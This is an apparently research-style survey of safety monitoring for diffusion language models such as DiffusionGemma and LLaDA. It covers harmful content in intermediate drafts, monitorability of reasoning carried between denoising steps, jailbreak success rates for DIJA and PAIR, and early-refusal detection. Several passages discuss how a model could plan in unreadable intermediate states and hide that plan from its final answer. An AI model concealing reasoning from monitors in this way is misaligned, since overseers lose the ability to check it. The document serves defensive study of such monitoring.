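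The operator could also check the finished answer first and then replay the real drafts. If the answer is harmful, the software discards it along with its drafts, so users see none of them. But users would still see any harmful drafts that led to a safe answer, so the operator would need to know how common such drafts are.

### What DiffusionGemma's drafts contain

The most detailed evidence on the content of drafts comes from the June 2026 study of DiffusionGemma by Engels and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people can still follow the reasoning of a model that doesn't write from left to right. In an autoregressive model, a long chain of reasoning has to pass through readable text. But DiffusionGemma passes both the draft and self-conditioning vectors from one step to the next, and people can't read the vectors directly.

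DiffusionGemma can carry out a longer sequence of computations than the matching Gemma 4 model without producing anything readable. Its longest such sequence is up to 28.6 times as long if nothing that passes between denoising steps counts as readable. That figure assumes all 48 steps, and the model usually needs only 12 to 16. If people can read what passes between the steps, the ratio falls to 1.1.

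Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors that the model passes between steps. At each position, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. The model scored as well as before on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks, and it did equally well when they kept the eight most likely tokens instead. A short list of candidate tokens for each position therefore holds most of what the model needs to carry from step to step.

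They then examined these candidates. DiffusionGemma answered 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in up to 1,024 tokens each. The researchers turned off early stopping so that every block went through all 48 steps. They put each candidate into the first of these groups that fitted:

1. The token that ended up in this position.
2. A token that ended up within ten positions of it.
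3. A token similar in meaning to the final one.
4. A token similar in meaning to one that ended up nearby.
5. Anything else.

With the 3% cutoff, more than 85% of the candidates fell into the first four groups, even in the earliest steps, so the drafts consist mostly of guesses at the final text. The lists of eight contained many more tokens from the last group, especially in late steps, when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token and the other seven are close to arbitrary.

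This suggests that the drafts of a harmless answer contain mostly harmless words. But the test classified each word separately, and harmless words can form a dangerous sentence. The draft "Always mix bleach with vinegar" differs from the final warning, "Never mix bleach with vinegar", only in its first word. The test would probably count "Always" as similar to "Never", because it measured similarity by comparing a Gemma model's word vectors, and words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors. If so, the test would classify every word of this dangerous draft as a guess at the final text.

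In the case studies, some drafts differ in substance from the final answer. In the square-numbers test, 12 was a candidate answer, then 9 became the leading candidate before the answer changed to 8. In other cases, the model settled on an answer before completing its reasoning and never corrected it. Wrong numbers are harmless here, but a draft about the maximum dose of a medicine could contain a dangerous figure that the final answer corrects.

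In the number-sequence test, the model was instructed to keep the digit 3 out of its answer. The 3 often appeared in the drafts because the model needed it for the calculation. Once the model replaced it with "Gold", the final text contained no trace of the digit, but sometimes the replacement failed.

A company might give a similar instruction about private data, such as replacing customers' names with their initials. If the model treated the names as it treated the digit, anyone who received the drafts could read the names, even though the final text followed the instruction. A guard model that looks for violent or illegal content wouldn't flag such a draft, because a name isn't harmful in itself.

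Engels and colleagues chose the case studies to illustrate behaviors that autoregressive models can't show. They list as open questions how often these behaviors occur and what triggers them.

### Whether a monitor needs to read the drafts

Drafts that never leave the server can't expose anything to users, but a monitor that ignores them might miss evidence. Engels and colleagues used a public set of tests to measure how much a monitor can learn from DiffusionGemma's finished text, including its written reasoning, and compared the results with Gemma 4's.

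In most of these tests, the researchers changed the prompt, for example by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question or the user's opinion to a question about ethics. The monitor then had to work out from the model's text whether the change had affected the answer. In two other tests, the monitor looked for evidence that the model had used a theorem the problem required.

The monitor did about equally well with both models. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 in every test. Since longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, the monitor might have done slightly better with DiffusionGemma if the lengths had matched.

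Engels and colleagues attach several caveats to this result:

- The answers were many blocks long, and from one block to the next DiffusionGemma writes in order, much as an autoregressive model does. Reasoning that fits into a single block might be harder to monitor.
- They left out five tests in which at least one of the models hardly reacted to the changed prompt. A test of whether the model lies about finishing a task gave no result, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it.
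- The readable drafts might be a product of how Google trained this model. Future diffusion models could have much longer blocks and less readable intermediate states.
- A person who reads a list of likely tokens could mistake deceptive reasoning for something harmless.

The tests measure whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer, not whether the answer or its drafts contain harmful content. They still give some support for moderating only the final text, because the monitor did as well on DiffusionGemma without seeing its drafts as it did on Gemma 4. The researchers note that adding the intermediate predictions from every step would make the monitor's input much longer and require more computation. They haven't tested whether the extra input would help.

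The number-sequence test shows that a monitor could in principle need the drafts, since the digit behind the calculation appears only in them. To study the risk, Engels and colleagues suggest training a version of DiffusionGemma to plan during the denoising steps and hide the plan from its final answer. Researchers could then check which monitors detect the plan.

### How often a safe answer has a harmful draft

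*Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that permissive phrases such as "Sure" in early drafts from LLaDA-1.5 often became refusals by the end. This doesn't show that the drafts contained harmful information, because a "Sure" with no instructions after it is useless.

Other results suggest that masked models may rarely write a harmful draft before giving a safe answer. *Beyond Token Positions* reports that signs of refusal appear mostly in the early denoising steps and at the start of the answer, so many refusals are probably recognizable almost from the beginning. Li and colleagues, who developed DiffuGuard, likewise found that early tokens shape the rest of the answer. In the tests reported in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, most risky tokens stayed risky. A model that starts writing something harmful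 will therefore often finish it.

These findings may not apply to DiffusionGemma or LLaDA 2.1. Both can also replace words they have already written, which gives them more ways to turn a harmful draft into a safe answer.

Literature searches found no count of answers that are safe at the end but harmful in some draft. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) did a similar count for mathematics. It followed the answer to each question through the denoising steps and sorted the questions into three groups: those the model got right at the end, those it never got right, and those it got right at some step but wrong at the end. It describes the last group as a notable portion of the questions. An experiment on safety could use the same method with "harmful" in place of "right" and measure

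$$r=\frac{\text{safe answers with at least one harmful draft}}{\text{all safe answers}}.$$

It could work like this:

1. Collect three sets of prompts: ordinary chat questions, harmless questions where one wrong word could hurt someone (about medicines or cleaning products, for example), and openly harmful requests that the model should refuse.
2. Run them through DiffusionGemma, LLaDA 2.1 and a plain masked model. At every step, save both the working text and the most likely token at each position.
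3. Have a guard model classify every draft and every final answer.
4. Show the flagged drafts to human annotators, mixed with a random sample of unflagged ones, without revealing which step each came from. Ask whether a reader could use the text to cause harm.
5. For each harmful draft behind a safe answer, record whether the final text still contains the harmful part and how many drafts in a row contained it.

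Results should be reported separately for each model and set of prompts, since the rate for questions about medicines could be much higher than the rate for ordinary chat. Step 4 is necessary because a guard model's false alarms can add up over the 48 or so drafts of a four-block answer.

The random words in DiffusionGemma's working text could cause further false alarms. The researchers could measure this effect by replacing some words in the safe final answers with random tokens, matching the amount of noise in the real drafts. If the guard model flags these altered answers about as often as the real drafts, noise probably causes most of its flags on the drafts.

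The computation would be cheap and would probably cost less than paying the annotators. At DiffusionGemma's benchmark speed of 1,479 tokens per second, one H100 chip could generate 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens in just under two hours. Checking their 480,000 drafts would take about nine hours at 68 milliseconds each, though a guard model may need longer for texts of this length.

A sample of 10,000 safe answers would also allow a fairly precise estimate. If none of them had harmful drafts, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. If they found none in 800 answers, the number of prompts in the WildChat test, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 270.

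If the rate turned out close to zero, an operator could reasonably replay real drafts to users after checking the finished answer. Streaming drafts live without checking each one would still be unsafe, because the late drafts of a harmful answer contain nearly all of its text.

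## How early a draft reveals the final text

The last few drafts of an answer are nearly identical to the final text, so acting on them has little advantage over checking the finished block. Monitoring drafts is worthwhile only if an early one predicts how the answer will end. If the prediction is wrong, the system either cuts off a harmless answer or lets a harmful one continue. Most of the evidence comes from refusals and mathematics, where researchers can easily tell how an answer ended.

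### Refusal words in early drafts

*Beyond Token Positions* follows refusals through the denoising steps of LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B. These models' safe answers to harmful requests are very uniform. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, 97% of LLaDA's safe answers followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the model's top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps (about ten steps in a run of 128) and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

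The researchers then compiled a longer list of refusal words by comparing each safety-trained model with its base version. They kept the words that safety training had made more likely early in answers to harmful requests and removed those also common in answers to programming tasks. A trajectory has a refusal signal if a listed word is the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions. The signal's persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps, before the position commits, in which the listed words' combined probability stays above a threshold.

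| | Trajectories with a refusal signal | Refusal committed | Mean persistence (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe answers | 98% | 4.1% | 7.41 |
| LLaDA, safe answers | 100% | 98% | 21.28 |
| Dream, unsafe answers | 96% | 2% | 4.86 |
| Dream, safe answers | 100% | 100% | 18.77 |

A refusal word in an early draft therefore barely helps predict how the answer will end. A monitor that passed every LLaDA trajectory with a refusal signal would pass 98% of the unsafe answers. Commitment separates safe from unsafe answers almost perfectly, but that is close to circular, because nearly all the safe answers are stock refusals. Persistence is more useful to a monitor because it builds up before the word commits. But the table gives only averages, which don't show how much the two groups overlap, and the error rate of a persistence rule depends on that overlap.

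Some of these signals may be unrelated to refusing. The threshold for LLaDA is a combined probability of only 0.6%, and its list includes "but", "information" and "provide". Those words are common in ordinary chat but rare in code, so the comparison with programming tasks wouldn't have removed them.

### Committing a refusal before it fades

The researchers also tested having the software commit "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step, provided the word was the top prediction somewhere in the answer. Doing this in the first few steps made unsafe answers less common, but the benefit for the base models largely disappeared after step 8.

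Their method, Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, uses this early window. At each step $t$ and position $i$, the software adds up the probabilities of the refusal words, $m_{\text{ref}}$, and of ten words typical of compliance, $m_{\text{cmp}}$. It looks for positions where

$$m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)\ge\tau\quad\text{and}\quad m_{\text{ref}}^i(t)\ge m_{\text{cmp}}^i(t)+0.001,$$

and where at least one refusal word is among the ten likeliest candidates. If all this holds for three steps in a row, the software commits the likeliest refusal word. It does so at most twice per answer, and only within the first eight steps and the first eight positions. The method needs no training, because the model already computes these probabilities.

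The table shows attack success before and after the change:

| Requests | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.3% → 1.6% | 1.9% → 0% |
| JailbreakBench | 1% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| HarmBench | 28.8% → 23.3% | 10% → 5.3% |
| StrongREJECT with DIJA | 8.6% → 6.7% | 3.8% → 1.0% |
| JailbreakBench with DIJA | 8% → 6% | 5% → 3% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.5% → 34% | 26.5% → 12.8% |

Accuracy on grade-school arithmetic and news classification fell by at most half a percentage point. Two people who read LLaDA's answers to the JailbreakBench requests with DIJA found a larger improvement than the automatic judge did, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, LLaDA's failure rate fell from 48% to 36%.

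DIJA succeeded much less often against undefended LLaDA here than in the tests of repair methods, so we don't know how well early commitment would defend against a stronger version of the attack. The accuracy tests are also a poor measure of false refusals, since arithmetic and news stories rarely sound like harmful requests.

### Correct answers that disappear

Early drafts are also unreliable in mathematics. Even in a plain masked model, the predictions for the remaining blanks can change at every step. *Time Is a Feature* reads an answer from these predictions at each step and compares it with the final answer. The table gives the results for LLaDA-8B-Instruct with short and long outputs. In the game Countdown, the model must combine three numbers to reach a target number.

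| Benchmark | 128 tokens: correct at the end | 128 tokens: correct at some step | 512 tokens: correct at the end | 512 tokens: correct at some step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) | 68.5% | 80.5% | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 27.4% | 40.2% | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 84.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 86.7% |
| Countdown | 20.3% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 21.1% |

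With short outputs, LLaDA got 31.5% of the GSM8K questions wrong, but in 38% of those cases it had predicted the right answer at an earlier step. The 38% includes lucky guesses, because a right answer at any one of the 64 steps counts. With longer outputs, the gap between the share of questions it got right at any step and the share it got right at the end nearly closed on GSM8K but stayed above 11 percentage points on MATH500.

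The researchers measure how much the answer varies with temporal semantic entropy. They group the predicted answers by meaning and add up the probability of each group, $q_k$:

$$\text{TSE}=-\sum_k q_k\log q_k.$$

If ten steps count equally and all give the same answer, the entropy is 0. If one step disagrees, it is 0.33, and if the steps split evenly between two answers, it is 0.69. Questions that LLaDA ultimately answered correctly had lower average entropy on all four benchmarks.

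A monitor could treat high entropy as a warning, but measuring entropy takes many steps. When the researchers used entropy as a training reward, they left out the first half of the steps because the answers there were too rough. They also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the answers from each step. Giving later steps much more weight raised accuracy by 1.5 points on average. With equal weights, accuracy on 256-token GSM8K answers fell from 76.3% to 73.4%. Voting also failed on Sudoku, where fewer than 5% of the intermediate answers were correct.

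### Early agreement and late changes

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, stress by contrast that the correct answer can emerge well before decoding ends. They looked only at questions that LLaDA eventually got right and recorded when the correct answer first became the top prediction. This had happened by the halfway point for 24.2% of GSM8K questions when the model filled in its most confident words first, as it usually does, and for 97.2% when it filled positions in random order.

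The 97% figure in the paper's summary comes from generating text in random order, which was less accurate in another of the paper's tests. Random order scored 63.8% on GSM8K, against 71.3% for the usual order. The random-order test also refined all 256 tokens together instead of in blocks of 32, so the order may not explain the whole difference.

These results are compatible with *Time Is a Feature*, because the two studies select different questions. Leaving out every question with a wrong final answer also leaves out every case where a correct early answer was later replaced by a wrong one. A monitor can't select questions this way, because it runs before the final answer exists.

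Li and colleagues also built a rule for stopping refinement early. Refinement stops when the gap between the model's raw scores for the two most likely words, averaged over all positions in the answer, reaches 7.5 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the second or 2.5 in the last. At a single position, a gap of 7.5 means the top word is about 1,800 times as likely as the second, while a gap of 2.5 means it is about 12 times as likely. With this rule, LLaDA needed about 160 steps instead of 256 on GSM8K and scored 77.9% instead of 77.1%. A safety monitor could likewise require stronger evidence in early drafts than in late ones.

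Changes to individual words are a poor warning sign. Frković, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, analyzed one remasking method in detail and found that the model usually refilled a remasked position with the same word. *Sumi* (2026) reports something similar for a uniform-noise model that got extra passes after finishing its text. Most of those passes replaced some words, but at most 1% of the final words differed from the original ones, and at most one answer in 30 changed.

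*Prefix-Denoising Consistency* (2026) tests stability using the finished answer instead of the drafts. It keeps the beginning of the answer and has the model write the rest again. The model usually reaches the same answer if the first one was correct, and does so less often if it was wrong. The method matched or beat voting across steps in all 15 settings, but rewriting the text takes extra computation.

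How early a draft becomes informative also depends on what the monitor must detect. In *Denoising Time Matters* (2026), disturbing the early steps changed a text's meaning much more than disturbing the late steps, which mostly affected wording. Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, trained probes on LLaDA's base model while it filled gaps in Wikipedia passages. At the first step, the probes identified a missing word's part of speech 58% of the time and its broad category of meaning 60% of the time, but the exact word only 13% of the time. The 13% figure understates how much information the model had about the exact word, because a third of the test words were missing from the probe's training data.

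Lu also recorded when each prediction stopped changing. Numbers settled first, after 3.4 of 32 steps on average, and grammatical words and punctuation settled last, after about 4.9. A prediction that stopped changing early wasn't always correct. In one run, about 62% of the words settled from the start were right, but only about 30% of those that settled between steps 5 and 9 were. The passages were at most 25 words long and 60% of each was already visible, so predictions would probably settle later when a model writes a whole answer.

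An early draft may show that an answer is about mixing cleaning products before it shows whether the first word is "Always" or "Never". Factual errors can also be hard to spot early. *TRE* (2026), which presents a detector for made-up facts, reports a weak signal in the early steps and a clear one only near the end. *DynHD* (2026) describes the evidence as spread over the whole trajectory. In either case, a monitor may detect a coming refusal well before it can detect a wrong dose of medicine.

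### Early steps or the middle of the answer

*Beyond Token Positions* suggests that the earliest steps and the opening words largely decide whether an answer is safe. Xie, Song and Luo (2026), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that the middle of the answer matters more, because text they inserted there before LLaDA began to write had more influence on whether the answer was harmful than text inserted at the start.

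The researchers then trained LLaDA to favor a refusal followed by an end marker between the 20th and 60th tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy the same way at the beginning of the answer. Eight attacks on AdvBench requests had an average success rate of 73% against the original model, 30% against the copy trained on the opening and 7% against the copy trained on the middle. The copy trained on the middle scored 68.3 on GSM8K, down from 69.8.

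Xie and colleagues vary a word's position in the answer, while *Beyond Token Positions* also varies the step at which a word commits. Position and step are related because LLaDA tends to fill in text from left to right. When LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in 32 steps, the average position of the new words rose almost in line with the step number. At that pace, the 20th to 60th tokens would commit in roughly steps 5 to 15, well after the first 8% of steps.

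The studies disagree about where text inserted before the first step has the most influence. In *Beyond Token Positions*, a short refusal at the start of the answer reduced unsafe answers from LLaDA's base model from 86% to 8%, while the same refusal three-quarters of the way through reduced them only to 42%. Xie and colleagues found that inserted text had more influence in the middle than at the start, but they used different wording in the two positions, so their test doesn't isolate the effect of position.

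In the same model, an early refusal may settle most answers, while a refusal in the middle stops an answer that has already begun to comply. But both studies measure how strongly a word influences the answer when someone inserts it or trains the model to write it. A monitor relies on how well the words that appear without such intervention predict the ending.

### Appearing, persisting and being committed

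A word appears when it becomes the model's top prediction at a position. It persists if it stays there over several steps, and it is committed once the decoding procedure fixes it in place. A monitor can react at any of these points, and waiting longer gives it better evidence but less time to act.

In this invented example, a masked model answers three requests. The table shows the model's top prediction at each step for the first word of each answer. The model commits that word at step 6.

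| Request and final answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refusal | Here | Sorry | Sorry | Sorry | Sorry | Sorry |
| Harmless request, helpful answer | Sorry | You | Sorry | Sorry | You | You |
| Harmful request, unsafe answer | Sorry | Sorry | Here | Here | Here | Here |

Suppose the software ends the answer with a refusal once "Sorry" has led for a set number of steps in a row:

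| Steps in a row required | Harmful request that the model refuses | Harmless request | Harmful request that the model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops at step 2 | Wrongly stops at step 1 | Stops at step 1 |
| 2 | Stops at step 3 | Wrongly stops at step 4 | Stops at step 2 |
| 3 | Stops at step 4 | Continues | Misses it |

Requiring three steps avoids the false alarm but delays the correct stop by two steps, or about 27 milliseconds at DiffusionGemma's speed. The bigger drawback is that the stricter rule misses an unsafe answer, because that answer's refusal signal fades too soon.

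If "Sorry" led by chance in 10% of harmless drafts, and the drafts were independent, it would lead in at least one of eight drafts 57% of the time, but in three consecutive drafts only about 0.5% of the time. Real drafts are correlated, so the benefit of requiring three in a row would be smaller.

The tests of early commitment don't show how large it is. The DIJA attack's success rate against LLaDA on JailbreakBench was 7% when the rule required one step, 8% with two, 6% with three and 5% with four. The benchmark has 100 harmful requests, so these results differ by at most three answers.

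The rule would also need changes for uniform-noise models. In DiffusionGemma, the sampler can replace an accepted word at the next step, as happened when the model changed its count of square numbers from 9 to 8, so the software would have to hold the refusal in place at every later step.

### Measuring errors at every step

The most useful test would measure how well different monitors predict the ending of the same answers at each step. Researchers could run it as follows:

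1. Generate answers to harmful and harmless requests, including harmless questions that sometimes get dangerous answers. Save every draft and the model's activations.
2. Have people label each final answer as safe or unsafe, without considering whether the request was harmful.
3. Train a guard model on the drafts and a probe on the activations, using these labels and a separate set of answers.
4. Set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flags 1% of safe answers over the whole trajectory, counting an answer as flagged if any of its drafts is.
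5. For each step $s$, report the share of unsafe answers that the monitor hasn't yet flagged:

$$\text{miss}(s)=P(\text{no flag in drafts }1,\dots,s\mid\text{final answer unsafe}).$$

The test also needs two baseline guard models, one that reads only the request and one that reads only the final text. If the request alone predicts the final text as well as the third draft does, reading the draft at that point does not improve the prediction.

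Existing results don't provide this comparison. *Beyond Token Positions* measures refusal by how often certain words appear, which doesn't show how often a monitor would be wrong. Liu and colleagues' work on hesitation labels the request rather than the answer.

If the probe caught 90% of unsafe answers by step 3 and the guard model didn't reach 90% until step 9, the probe would save about 80 milliseconds per stopped block on DiffusionGemma, which is hardly enough to justify a new monitor. The six steps could matter more for repair, because the model would have written less of the answer to fit the harmful part. Researchers could test this by masking the same unsafe passages at step 3 and at step 9, then comparing how many of the finished answers are both safe and useful.
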